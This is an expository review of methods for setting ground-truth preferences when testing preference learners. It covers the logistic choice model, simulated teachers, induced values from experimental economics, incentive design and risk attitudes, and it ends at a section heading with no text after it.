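# Assigning ground-truth preferences to people when evaluating preference learners

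## Why the true preferences are missing and what can stand in for them

A preference learner is a system that infers what a person wants from their choices, corrections, words or reactions. Developers use such systems to adapt robots to their owners and to train chatbots on the judgements of paid raters. Preference learners are difficult to test because nobody can observe the preferences they are meant to infer. Researchers have two main ways to address this. They can give study participants a known objective, by paying them to pursue it or teaching it to them, and check whether the learner recovers it. Or they can measure the participants' own preferences as carefully as possible and treat that measurement as the truth.

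A shopkeeper might have a delivery robot and an app that shows her two routes across town every evening. She taps the one she prefers. After a few weeks, the robot should plan routes she would approve of, including ones she has never seen.

### From wants to choices

Each route is a trajectory, a sequence of situations and actions, and a short piece of one is a segment. A reward function gives each outcome or step a number, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. The sum of those numbers along a trajectory is its return. Many learners, including the one built for robot arms in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), treat the reward as a weighted sum of features, so learning what someone wants means finding the weights.

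Suppose the shopkeeper's true weights are −1 for each minute and −3 for each crossing of a busy road. A quiet route of 12 minutes with no crossing has a return of −12. A direct route of 8 minutes with one crossing has a return of −11. She wants the direct route slightly more, but she won't tap it every time. A preference model is an assumption about how a reward function turns into expressed choices, and the usual one is the logistic rule, also called the Boltzmann rule:

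$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

Here G is the return, and β sets how reliably she chooses the route with the higher return. If the direct route's return is higher by 1, she taps it about 73 percent of the time with β = 1, 95 percent with β = 3, and 50 percent with β = 0.

The learner searches for the weights that make her taps most probable under the rule. If she picks the direct route in 73 of 100 such comparisons, and the learner already has the weight on minutes and the value of β, it estimates a weight of about −3 for a crossing. If she picks it in only 27, the estimate is −5. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that economists and psychologists have long used the same formula, called the Luce-Shepard choice rule. It is still an assumption about the shopkeeper, and the estimated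 weights depend heavily on it.

### Why predicting her next choice is not enough

The obvious way to test a preference learner is to hold back some of a person's choices and count how many it predicts correctly. Developers of reward models for chatbots mostly do this. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes accuracy on ranked pairs as the main measure in use, and warns that it can mislead when the pairs differ from the outputs a chatbot produces in training.

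A worse problem would remain even if the pairs were more representative. Suppose the app draws both routes on a small map and the shopkeeper tends to tap whichever line looks straighter. She doesn't care about straight lines, and would often choose differently if she had walked both routes. But the held-back taps have the same bias as the training taps, so a learner that favors straight lines would pass the test and score higher than one that had somehow learned her real preferences.

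Something like this seems to happen with chatbots. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that human judgements favour longer answers and answers that match the user's beliefs. It cites work in which two methods of removing the preference for length also lowered the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices. Longer answers are sometimes better, so the methods may have removed something raters really wanted. But some of the original accuracy may instead have come from predicting the raters' bias, and the choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

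Adding more raters does not remove a bias they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) models this for raters under stress by assuming that a rater's score for an answer depends on the rater's state, so the training data reflect an average over states. If states vary independently around a stable preference, they act like noise and average out in a larger dataset. If most raters are in a state that shifts their judgements in the same direction, the shift remains after averaging and enters the learned reward. Checking whether raters agree with one another does not detect the shift, because it affects most of them in the same way. That stress shifts ratings like this is a hypothesis the paper proposes to test, but the same reasoning applies to any shared bias.

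Even unbiased choices don't fully determine a person's reward function, because different reward functions can produce the same choices. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every weight and halving β changes neither the shopkeeper's choice probabilities nor the best route. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that ambiguity matters only when the reward functions that fit the data lead to different results in the intended use.

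Knox and colleagues give cases where it matters. In one, a safe action earns 0, while a risky action has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. Someone who always picks the better outcome ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. Her choices are therefore the same in both cases, but the risky action loses half a point on average if the win is worth 9 and gains half a point if it is worth 11, so the right action changes. Another case involves adding a constant to the reward. If the shopkeeper compares only clips of equal length, rewards of −1 and +1 per minute explain her taps equally well, but a robot that maximises the second would never arrive, because it earns more reward for every minute it keeps travelling.

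How serious this is depends on how much one trusts the logistic rule. Under that rule, how often she makes mistakes is evidence of how much more she wants one route than another. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) builds on a proof that, if people who see everything relevant compare whole sequences and err exactly according to the rule, their choice probabilities fully determine the best behaviour. Knox and colleagues call reliance on such a specific form of noise an "undesirable crutch", and that seems right for real people, whose mistakes need not follow a formula.

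Without any assumption about the mistakes people make, almost any preferences could explain their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns wants into actions, biases included. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The shopkeeper may want quick routes and choose sensibly, or she may want slow routes and reliably choose the wrong one. They argue that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't settle the question, because the reversed reward and its planner are together about as simple as the sensible pair. Inferring her preferences therefore requires an assumption about her wants or her errors that her behaviour does not supply.

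One could hope that all this is mostly theoretical, and that a learner with enough data and high accuracy will usually be fine. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, give good reason to doubt it. They started from three simulated robot tasks with a known reward, generated 52,326 comparisons from it, and trained a learner on those. The learned rewards predicted held-out comparisons with 93 to 98 percent accuracy. Then they trained robots to maximise the learned rewards:

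| Task | Accuracy on held-out choices | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples brought the spoon toward the mouth from the front. The learner based its reward on the signed distance between spoon and mouth, where minus five counts as better than zero, so it rewarded the robot for moving the spoon behind the patient's head. The comparisons contained no human bias. The researchers could measure the failure only because they had written down the true reward beforehand.

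### Giving people an objective the learner cannot see

With human participants, researchers can get the same advantage by supplying the preference themselves. Knox and colleagues say in an appendix that many studies of human input share this design. Researchers teach participants a specific measure of success, pay them to do well on it, or both. The participants then give input to an algorithm that has no access to the measure, and the researchers use the measure to score the algorithm's output. In Knox and colleagues' own experiment, which follows this design, participants judged clips of a delivery van after learning what each event cost in dollars.

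Recent robot studies work the same way. *CRED* (2026), which introduces a method for choosing what to ask people, used task instructions that defined a ground-truth reward and then asked each participant six questions per task. Because the reward was assigned, the researchers could check the inferred reward against it. On a tabletop task, the median correlation between the two was 0.97 for CRED's method, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods.

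The design also speaks to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. If the experimenter knows the reward function, the participant's behaviour reveals the planner: how this person turns that goal into choices, errors and all. But that works only if the participant really holds the goal. The whole argument runs along a chain:

assigned objective → objective adopted → choices expressed → reward learned → score

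Adoption is how well a participant understands the assigned objective and acts on it. Participants may misread the instructions, forget parts of them, lose interest partway through, or let their own preferences affect their answers. A study can lose much of its data this way. Knox and colleagues discarded the data of 93 of their 143 participants, some for failing a comprehension test and the rest for preferring a clearly bad outcome.

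A participant can fully adopt the objective and still make choices that don't match it. Merker and colleagues base their method on the fact that people can attend to only a few things at once. In their version of the logistic rule, each feature has its own β, and a feature the person overlooks gets a β of zero, so it has no effect on the predicted choice. The way a behavior looks can also affect choices. In the *Residual Reward Models* (2025) human study, five volunteers compared clips with the true return printed above each one. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect.

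People may also apply the objective using a different rule from the one researchers expect. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compared participants' choices with two rules, both based on the same true reward. One adds up the reward within the clip. The other, called regret, measures how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best available. The control group's choices matched the sum-of-rewards rule 54.8 percent of the time and the regret rule 69.9 percent. Researchers who used only the sum-of-rewards rule would have concluded that this group barely understood the task. When participants were steered toward that rule, their choices matched it 65.2 percent of the time.

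The algorithm infers a reward from the person's choices. This inference can fail because the questions were too few or too alike, as with the spoon that always came from the front, or because the preference model is wrong. It is still unclear how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, in the worst case, a model of the human that is very close to the truth can still lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But it also proves that, under fairly mild conditions on how people behave, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

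Researchers often score a learned reward by training a robot to maximise it and measuring how much true reward the robot earns. A badly trained robot will score poorly even if the learned reward is correct. Tien and colleagues ruled out bad training as the cause of their robots' poor behaviour by showing that the learned reward rated that behaviour above the truly optimal behaviour.

A low score does not show which step failed, so a good study also measures an intermediate step, such as how well people understood the assigned objective or how often their choices agreed with it. A high score is better evidence, though errors can occasionally help. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compared people with a program that answered from the task's true reward. On one task, a simulated walking robot called Ant, the learner scored higher on the true reward when it was trained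 on people's answers. This was probably because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which differed slightly from the true reward but made the task easier to learn.

### Payment, instruction and people's own preferences

An experimenter could pay a participant to play the shopkeeper, starting from a fixed sum and deducting ten cents for every minute and thirty cents for every crossing. Economists have created preferences this way since the 1960s. They call these induced values, to distinguish them from the homegrown values a person already has. Payment is useful for testing whether a learner can recover an objective that people have a material reason to pursue, including when pursuing it takes effort. It works only if the experimenter can price the outcomes and the stakes are large enough for the participant to care about the difference between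 two routes.

Researchers can instead tell participants what objective to pursue, without tying their pay to it. Knox and colleagues expressed their van's rewards in dollars but paid every participant a flat $5 however they answered. This approach tests the narrower question of whether the learner recovers a goal that people understand and try in good faith to convey, which is often enough for comparing two learning algorithms. It also works for objectives that would be strange to price, such as keeping a full coffee mug away from a laptop. But instruction gives participants no reason to care about the objective, so the approach depends on their understanding and goodwill.

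Researchers can also use the preferences participants already have, eliciting them with a survey, ratings, or choices set aside for testing. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) recruited graduate students and postdoctoral researchers as volunteers. Its algorithm picked the first 15 prompts and responses for each volunteer, and the next 15 were picked at random, so the later answers can serve as a check that the algorithm did not select for itself. Of these standards, only elicited preferences can show whether a learner works on preferences nobody assigned. Their weakness is that they are the same kind of evidence as the learner's input, so a participant who picks the same option every time in training will do so in the test as well.

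### Simulated respondents

A cheaper option is to replace people with a program that uses a reward function to compare two clips and picks the one with the higher return. The true preferences are then known exactly, because the researcher wrote the reward function. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for robots that learn from comparisons, takes this approach because researchers have no access to a real person's reward function, and because a simulated teacher gives instant answers that anyone can reproduce.

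Since a teacher who never errs is unrealistic, the benchmark added five deliberate imperfections and tested them one at a time:

- choosing by the logistic rule, with β = 1, instead of always picking the better clip
- giving the wrong answer at random in 10 percent of cases
- weighting the end of a clip more heavily than its beginning
- skipping a question when neither clip shows good behaviour
- declaring a tie when the two returns are close

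The two learning algorithms in the comparison did fairly well when the answers were correct, but often did poorly with teachers that could give wrong ones. On a hard walking task, the teachers that skipped questions or declared ties were even more useful than the perfect teacher. Such findings are worth having, and an experimenter can get many of them without recruiting anyone. They concern the last part of the chain, from choices to learned reward to score.

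However, a programmed teacher lacks the human part of the chain, even with imperfections added. It has no instructions to misunderstand, and its answers follow the objective by construction, except for the errors someone wrote in. If a random 10 percent of its answers are wrong, those errors are unrelated to what the clips show, so they are much easier to average away than a person's taste for straight lines. Someone could program that taste in too, but only after noticing it in people. Using a teacher that follows the logistic rule is also somewhat circular, because its errors follow the pattern that most learners assume.

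In practice, people and programs do give different results. With 700 comparisons, the 2017 study found that human answers were between half as efficient and equally efficient as simulated ones on every task except Ant. Even this comparison favors the human answers, since one of the researchers answered the questions for two of the tasks and presumably knew the objective very well. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), found similar performance in most games but clearly worse results with people in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The paper attributes this largely to people trying to steer the agent by rewarding steps they thought would help, which taught it the wrong reward.

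The difference between scripted and human teachers can also change which algorithm looks best. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that on some easy tasks the older methods did better with scripted teachers than with human ones, and concludes that tests on scripted teachers can mislead. People are sometimes better teachers, as in a maze task where they noticed that the robot was heading in the right direction and the script failed to detect it. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) tested three methods with both kinds of teacher. One did much worse with the script, while the other two performed about the same with either. Simulated teachers also tend to be uniform, whereas Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, found substantial differences between participants who rated the same two robotic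 tasks.

*MENTOR* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. Human and synthetic labels differed in 10 to 20 percent of cases, yet robots learned at comparable rates from both, and the paper suggests that synthetic labels could replace human ones in its other experiments. The comparison covered two simple domains, pushing an object and moving between four rooms, where anyone watching can probably see what counts as progress. Synthetic labels may well be enough for tasks like these, but the result is weak evidence that they can replace human labels when an objective has several conflicting parts.

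Simulation is most useful before a human study. Knox and colleagues tuned their learning algorithms on simulated choices until each could solve the delivery task perfectly, then trained them on choices from people. If a learner fails on simulated choices, there is no point in paying participants. If it succeeds but then does badly with people, the researchers can look for the cause in what the participants understood, how they chose, or a preference model that does not fit them.

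## Creating preferences by payment

Experimental economists faced the problem of unobservable preferences long before anyone trained a robot on human choices. They wanted to know whether markets bring together the buyers who value a good most and the sellers who can supply it most cheaply. To check, they had to know what the good was worth to each trader, which nobody knows for a real good. Vernon Smith instead had people trade something worthless in itself and promised to pay them for it. He developed the idea in seminars at Purdue University in the 1960s and published it as *Experimental economics* (1976).

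### How a promise of money creates a value

Each buyer receives a private schedule R(q), the amount the experimenter will pay for q units of a commodity that exists only on paper. Suppose the experimenter will pay $5 for one unit, $8 for two and $9 for three. If the market price is $2 per unit, the buyer keeps $3 after buying one unit, $4 after buying two and $3 after buying three. A buyer who prefers more money to less will buy two. At a price of $4, she would buy only one.

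In general, the buyer chooses q to maximise u(R(q) − pq), where R(q) is the experimenter's payment to her for q units, p is the price per unit, and u is the buyer's utility for money. Smith (1980) shows in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* that she buys until the payment for one more unit equals the price. This condition does not depend on u, as long as u rises with money, so the experimenter knows her demand without knowing how much she values a dollar.

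The same reasoning works when pay depends on two things at once, which is the usual situation for a preference learner. If the participant who plays the shopkeeper loses ten cents for each minute and thirty cents for each crossing, she should accept up to three extra minutes to avoid a crossing, whether she is rich or poor. The learner has to recover that three-to-one ratio from her taps.

Smith argues that a preference created by payment is real, because shares and banknotes get their value in the same way. Nobody would buy stock in Chrysler, for example, without a claim on the company's earnings and assets. People act on such values in simple trading tasks. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Incentives*, a handbook chapter on paying participants, report that laboratory traders with induced values capture close to 100 percent of the possible gains within a few repetitions of a double auction, where buyers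 and sellers both call out prices, as on most stock exchanges. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) set up markets for tokens with an induced value. The tokens changed hands as often as theory predicted, while coffee mugs changed hands less often than predicted.

### The conditions

Smith gave the fullest account of when this works in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science*, a 1982 paper that built on work by the economist Louis Wilde. Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of course notes, goes through the conditions. Four of them concern control over what participants want:

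- Nonsatiation: participants always want more of the reward.
- Saliency: their pay depends on what they do, and they understand how. A fee for showing up doesn't count.
- Dominance: the pay outweighs whatever else they care about in the task, including the effort it takes.
- Privacy: they know only their own pay, so envy and generosity have nothing to work on.

Dominance is the hardest to guarantee. In the 1980 paper, Smith writes a participant's utility as U(M, E), where M is money and E is the effort of earning it. The experimenter sets M but can't observe how much the effort bothers her. Payment therefore fixes the gross value of an action but leaves its net value unknown, which Smith calls a "principle of indeterminacy". In practice, he kept tasks simple relative to the reward and added a small commission, five cents per trade in two of his experiments, to compensate for the effort of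 trading. If comparing two maps tires the shopkeeper, she maximises her pay minus her effort and may stop looking closely when the routes seem similar.

Other motives can be stronger than the wish to avoid effort. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. Cox and Sadiraj describe a version run in India with sums worth $0.41, $4.10, $41 and $410, in which people refused 36, 43, 28 and 4 percent of offers, respectively. Refusals nearly disappeared only at the largest sum, which was about 200 days' average wages. No preference-learning study will pay that much, so it is safer to assign objectives that participants have no strong reason to resist.

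Privacy is usually easy to arrange because most participants in these studies answer alone. It mattered more in Smith's markets. In those where competition should have given all the gains to one side, prices settled less readily when traders could see each other's values and costs.

Even after an experiment, it is hard to tell whether the pay was sufficient. Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, counts "adequate" payoffs among the auxiliary hypotheses, the assumptions a researcher makes along with the theory under test. If the result contradicts the theory, the theory may be wrong or the payoffs may have been too small. Similarly, a preference learner may score badly because it learned poorly or because the pay was too small to give participants the intended preferences.

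### Reading rewards from faces

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) set out to have a robot learn from the facial expressions and head movements that people make unintentionally while watching it. This required footage of people's reactions, labelled with how good or bad each event was for the viewer. The researchers got those labels by tying the viewers' pay to the events.

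Participants watched a simulated taxi drive around a small grid. It earned $6 for each passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. Each participant began with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions. After every session the researchers added or removed chips according to the taxi's score, and at the end participants exchanged their chips for a gift card. Participants had driven the taxi themselves in a practice round, so that their later facial reactions would not reflect getting used to the game.

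The taxi was designed to be erratic. It picked at random between seeking passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, and sometimes changed its plan halfway. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched it while a camera filmed them. The researchers said only that they were recording reactions for research, and never asked the participants to teach the taxi anything.

Payment suited this study much better than instruction would have. A viewer who is told to want the taxi to succeed, and who knows she is being filmed, may put on reactions that seem to fit that goal. Smith noted in 1980 that having participants act as if profits were real can be useful, but that the results are then more likely to vary with the experimenter, the group and the task. A viewer with her own money at stake has a reason to care whether the taxi succeeds, and the experimenters don't have to mention her facial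 expressions.

The pay was not salient in the economists' sense, because nothing the viewers did affected the taxi's route. They chose which vehicle to lease, but did not know that the choice changed only its appearance. Cui and colleagues added the choice in the hope of getting people more invested. For involuntary reactions, having pay that does not depend on behaviour is an advantage. Viewers who knew that their expressions steered the taxi would have had a financial reason to exaggerate them, and the paper lists this sort of manipulation as a risk if people use such a system in practice.

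Before building the learner, the six authors tried the task themselves. Each watched one episode per participant, with the three kinds of object disguised as coloured shapes, and used the participant's reactions to rank the objects by reward. They scored the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guessing. Their averages were 0.569, 0.294, 0.255, 0.216, 0.098 and −0.176, with a mean of 0.209. A score of 0.209 means ordering about 60 percent of the pairs of objects correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Only the best author, who ordered about 78 percent correctly, did significantly better than chance after a correction for running six tests.

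So the signal was there, but it was faint. The learner was a neural network that received facial-muscle and head movements and predicted whether the taxi had just earned +6, −1 or −5. It had no information about what the taxi was doing, so that the researchers could reuse it on other tasks. Adding up its predictions over an episode gave the most probable ranking of the objects. Cui and colleagues tested it in three ways:

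- On held-out episodes from the same 17 people, it ranked the objects significantly better than chance (p = 0.002). A version trained without the researchers' hand-made labels of smiles, nods and other gestures also passed (p = 0.02).
- Ten new people watched a taxi that updated its beliefs from their reactions as it drove. It earned more than a random policy in nine sessions. In seven, it ended up judging a reward ranking that leads to optimal driving the most probable.
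- Fourteen of the original participants watched a real robot arm sort cans into a recycling bin, for $2 per correct item and −$1 per wrong one. After averaging over viewers, the learner's ranking of eight arm movements had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking (p = 0.034).

The robot-arm result is the most impressive of these because the task was new to the learner. However, it relies on averaging over the group, so it provides little evidence of how well the learner can learn one person's preferences. The test with new viewers most closely resembles real use, but the paper calls it preliminary.

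Because the reward was known, the researchers could also check some common assumptions about facial expressions. Smiles made up a large share of the gestures but had little relation to whether something good or bad had just happened, although several earlier systems had treated a smile as approval. Reactions to losing $1 and losing $5 also looked much alike, so a single gesture was better evidence of whether an event was good or bad than of how bad it was.

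A weakness of the design is that every participant had the same reward function, and it agreed with common sense. Most people already think that picking up passengers is good and hitting parked cars is bad, so some viewers may have winced at a crash for reasons unrelated to the $5. Paying half the participants for hitting roadblocks would have separated the preferences created by payment from the ones they already had. An unpaid group would have shown how much the poker chips contributed.

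### Paying for the robot or for the answers

Most preference learners ask people questions, so the experimenter has to decide what to pay them for. The two obvious options are the trained robot's performance and the answers themselves. Studies that pay a flat fee and only describe the rewards in dollars, like Knox and colleagues' van study, avoid this decision.

Paying participants for the robot's performance matches the purpose of the exercise. The participant wants the robot to do well, so she tries to convey the objective, and nobody has to define a correct answer. But any single answer barely affects her pay. The shopkeeper's direct route is better as long as a crossing counts as less than four minutes, and the true figure is three. If a careless answer moves the learner's estimate from 3 to 3.2, the robot still drives the same route and her pay doesn't change.

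Her pay would also depend on things she cannot control, such as luck in training. In a study that compares two algorithms, people assigned to the worse one would earn less for equally good answers. She might also start answering strategically, as people did in the 2018 Atari study.

Paying for each answer makes the incentive direct, but the experimenter then needs a rule for which answer is right. If the rule is to pick the clip with the higher total reward, participants who would otherwise judge by regret lose money. If they can work out the rule, they will probably switch to it. That is acceptable when comparing two algorithms that both assume people judge by total reward, but it ruins a study of which preference model describes people, because participants' answers would reflect the rule they were paid to follow.

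The size of the payment also matters. An experimenter can charge a fixed penalty for every wrong answer or pay the participant whatever the chosen clip is worth. Under the second scheme, confusing two nearly equal clips costs almost nothing, so a sensible participant saves her effort for comparisons where the difference is large. Her errors will then be concentrated in the close comparisons, roughly as the logistic rule assumes. Under a fixed penalty, a wrong answer costs the same however close the clips are, which gives her a reason to work hardest on the close comparisons. A learner that estimates the strength of her preferences from her error rates could therefore produce different estimates under the two schemes, even though the assigned reward is the same.

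### How little a careless answer costs

Paying for every answer is expensive, so researchers often draw one at random at the end and pay only for that. Suppose a participant answers 50 questions and loses $1 if the answer drawn is wrong. Each wrong answer costs her 2 cents on average. A blind guess between two options is right half the time, so it costs her 1 cent on average. If a careful comparison always gives the right answer but takes 20 seconds longer than a guess, she earns $1.80 per hour of extra time.

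For a fixed bonus, changing the number of answers drawn doesn't change the average stake per question. If the experimenter draws k of n answers and deducts L for each wrong one, a wrong answer costs the participant kL/n on average. The participant can lose at most kL, so the experimenter must set aside a bonus of kL, and the average stake per question is that bonus divided by n. A $10 bonus puts an average of 20 cents on each of 50 questions, or a dollar on each of 10.

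The problem is worse if the payment follows the assigned values directly. The shopkeeper's two routes differ by 10 cents, so if the experimenter draws one answer in 50 to pay, the shopkeeper's choice between them is worth a fifth of a cent on average. That is unlikely to outweigh the effort of reading two maps.

The calculation assumes that people respond to averages, but a participant may well think more about losing a whole dollar than about the small chance of losing it. *Pay Few Subjects but Pay Them Well* examines a similar trade-off for choices between lotteries. It holds the expected cost per choice constant and compares larger amounts with amounts one-fifth the size, paid to 20 of 60 participants.

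The only sure ways to increase the money riding on each answer are to offer a larger bonus or ask fewer questions. Asking fewer questions may be fine for a method that needs six answers per task, but not for one that needs 700 comparisons, where even a $20 bonus comes to less than 3 cents per comparison. When a method needs that many answers, their quality will mostly depend on participants' goodwill and interest in the task, as it does with a flat fee.

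### Whether pay changes what people do

People may answer carefully even without incentives. The best-known review of how incentives affect performance, by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth in 1999, covered 74 studies. As Cox and Sadiraj summarise it, 22 of the studies found that incentives improved average performance, 28 found no effect and 9 found that incentives made it worse. A later review by Ralph Hertwig and Andreas Ortmann found the improvements mainly in studies of judgements and decisions, while the null results came from games and markets. Answering comparison questions is a judgement task, so there is some reason to expect pay to help.

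Comparing average responses can also miss the effect of payment that matters most here, which is the change in variance. Smith and James Walker reported in 1993 that larger rewards reduced the variance of people's responses. In the logistic rule, this is a higher β. A preference learner would need fewer answers from such participants even if their typical answer had not changed. A β estimated from well-paid participants may therefore be too high for ordinary users, who are not paid to answer carefully.

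A 1996 experiment by Cox and David Grether, described by Cox and Sadiraj, shows how not paying participants can produce a false preference. It concerned preference reversals, in which people choose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, yet ask a higher price for the unlikely one. In one treatment, a clock showed a falling price, and participants were supposed to leave when it reached the lowest price they would accept. For a bet that could win $16, the clock started at $16 and fell by five cents a second, so it took about four minutes to reach the bet's average value of $3.85. Many participants with imaginary payoffs left early, apparently because they were bored, so the experiment recorded a high price for the bet. Those who played for real money stayed long enough to give prices that agreed with their choices.

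Even with pay, reversals persisted in markets without repetition. They also persisted when participants stated a price outside a market, no matter how often they repeated the task. An earlier study by Grether and Charles Plott found slightly more reversals with real money. Cox and Sadiraj's explanation is that larger payoffs can motivate someone who is lazy or distracted, but do little for someone who has misunderstood the task and doesn't know it.

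They also note that real payment may be unnecessary when people enjoy the game, as they do in some trading experiments. Judging hundreds of short robot clips is probably more tedious. If so, payment matters more for preference learning than the mixed results across 74 studies suggest, and researchers could test this cheaply by paying half of their participants a flat fee.

### When outcomes involve chance

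Everything so far has relied on participants ranking sure amounts of money, which everyone who wants more money ranks in the same way. But they may rank gambles differently. Cox and Sadiraj give the example of someone whose utility is the square root of the money she receives. She can have 30 for certain, or an even chance of 100 or nothing. The gamble is worth 50 on average, but she takes the 30 because its utility is about 5.5 and the gamble's expected utility is 5.

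Suppose the experimenter meant these amounts as the assigned reward function, and the learner assumes that people choose the option with the higher average reward. The learner will then estimate that the big win is worth less than 60. This estimate fits the participant's choice but not the assigned reward, because paying her did not give her the experimenter's attitude to risk. The problem comes up whenever participants compare policies with uncertain results, such as a fast route that sometimes ends in a collision.

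Paying for several choices can change which option a person prefers. If the same person makes that choice twice and receives both results, two safe choices have a utility of √60, or about 7.7. Two gambles have an expected utility of about 8.5. She now prefers to gamble both times, although her attitude to money hasn't changed. This is one reason economists often pay for only one choice, drawn at random.

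Random draws also have a problem, because a person may not treat each choice as if it were the only one. In one of Cox and Sadiraj's own experiments, 83 percent of people chose an even chance of €10 or nothing over a certain €4 when that was their only decision. The share was 52 percent when people had first made a related choice and only one of the two would count. This is much less of a concern when the options are sure amounts of money, because choosing the larger amount improves one possible result of the draw and leaves the others unchanged.

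Economists have a clever repair for risk attitudes, which is to pay in lottery tickets. Participants earn points, and each point adds one percentage point to their chance of winning a fixed prize. There are then only two possible outcomes, so the experimenter can set the utility of winning at 1 and of not winning at 0:

$$\text{expected utility} = P(\text{win}) \times 1 + P(\text{no win}) \times 0 = \frac{\text{expected points}}{100}$$

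The person in the example would now choose between 30 points and an even chance of 100 points or none. The first option gives her a 30 percent chance of the prize and the second a 50 percent chance, so she should gamble however cautious she is with money. In theory the tickets make her risk neutral, meaning she cares only about the average number of points. This holds only if she prefers a better chance of the prize and treats a chance of a chance as a single overall probability.

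Cedric Smith proposed the method in 1961, and Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf first used it in an experiment in 1979. Joyce Berg and colleagues published a test of it in 1986, and Berg was still arguing for it in 2008. Cox and Sadiraj describe the tests overall as conflicting.

The most damaging result came from Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink's *Money Does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior* (1999). Participants paid in tickets departed further from risk neutrality than those paid in money. The gap grew when participants could easily look up the average value of each option, which should have made the right choice easier. Experimenters largely stopped using the method afterward.

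Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2013) revived the binary lottery procedure with a simple test in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*. Their participants were generally risk averse when they played for money, and playing for lottery tickets instead moved their choices significantly towards risk neutrality. The result also held when people made several choices.

Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, gave 119 people two standard tests of risk attitude, with tickets for a €5 prize instead of money. If paying in tickets made people risk neutral, everyone would have picked the option with the most expected tickets. In the first test 34 percent did, and in the second 17 percent. Only 11 people did so in both. Choices in the second test were statistically indistinguishable from those of 947 people who had taken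 it for money in earlier experiments at the same laboratory. The version published in 2021 also reports that fewer than half of participants were risk neutral.

Weak incentives may explain part of this. In the second test, participants made ten choices, each with a one in twenty chance of counting. A mistake on the fifth choice lost them 3.5 tickets, worth 17.5 cents, if that choice counted, so it cost them less than a cent on average. But carelessness should produce mistakes in both directions, and 74 percent of participants leaned towards the safe side while only 9 percent leaned towards the risky one. Participants seem to have treated tickets much like money. Since tickets also make the instructions harder to follow, they look like a poor choice for a preference-learning study, whose participants already have an unfamiliar objective to learn.

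Averaging seems to work better. Oechssler and Sofianos point to two experiments in which participants received the average result of many plays (for example, 50) of the same decision instead of the result of one. Bids in an auction moved much closer to the risk-neutral prediction, and most people who chose between lotteries behaved as if they were risk neutral. Luck mostly cancels out over that many plays, so even a cautious person can go by the average. A preference-learning study can do the same by paying participants a policy's average earnings over many runs and telling them so before they compare policies.

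## Teaching an objective with exact numbers

Instead of paying participants for outcomes, an experimenter can assign each outcome a value and teach participants the numbers. Knox and colleagues did this in their delivery-van study, the fullest example of an instructed objective. Because the numbers were exact, the researchers could calculate the value of every clip and compare it with participants' choices. The participants mostly understood the numbers but didn't use them the way most preference learners assume.

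### Learning what the van earns

The van moves one square at a time on a ten-by-ten grid. Its rewards are:

- +50 for reaching the destination, which ends the trip
- −50 for hitting a sheep, which also ends the trip
- −1 for each move on ordinary road, or −2 on brick
- +1 for a coin and −1 for a roadblock, on top of the cost of the move

The van can collect the same coin repeatedly, but a coin at best cancels the cost of getting it. The most profitable plan from every square is to drive to the destination.

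The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The instructions avoided jargon by expressing every reward in dollars and describing the goal as making the van as profitable as possible. Between the instructions, participants drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two ideas. They finished with two drives on the map used for the real questions. The researchers wanted the driving to give people a sense of how good or bad various behaviours were, which a list of prices may not convey.

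Participants then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Most clips were three moves long. Participants could pick the left clip, the right clip, "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. The flat $5 payment was meant to equal $15 an hour, which implies a session of about 20 minutes. After the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task or seemed inattentive, they had 1,812 judgements from 50 participants.

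They designed the map to make bad driving easy to spot but the best route hard to work out from most squares. Many real tasks are like this. For example, someone can see that a robot is about to knock over a glass without knowing the best way to clear the table.

### Two ways to judge the same clip

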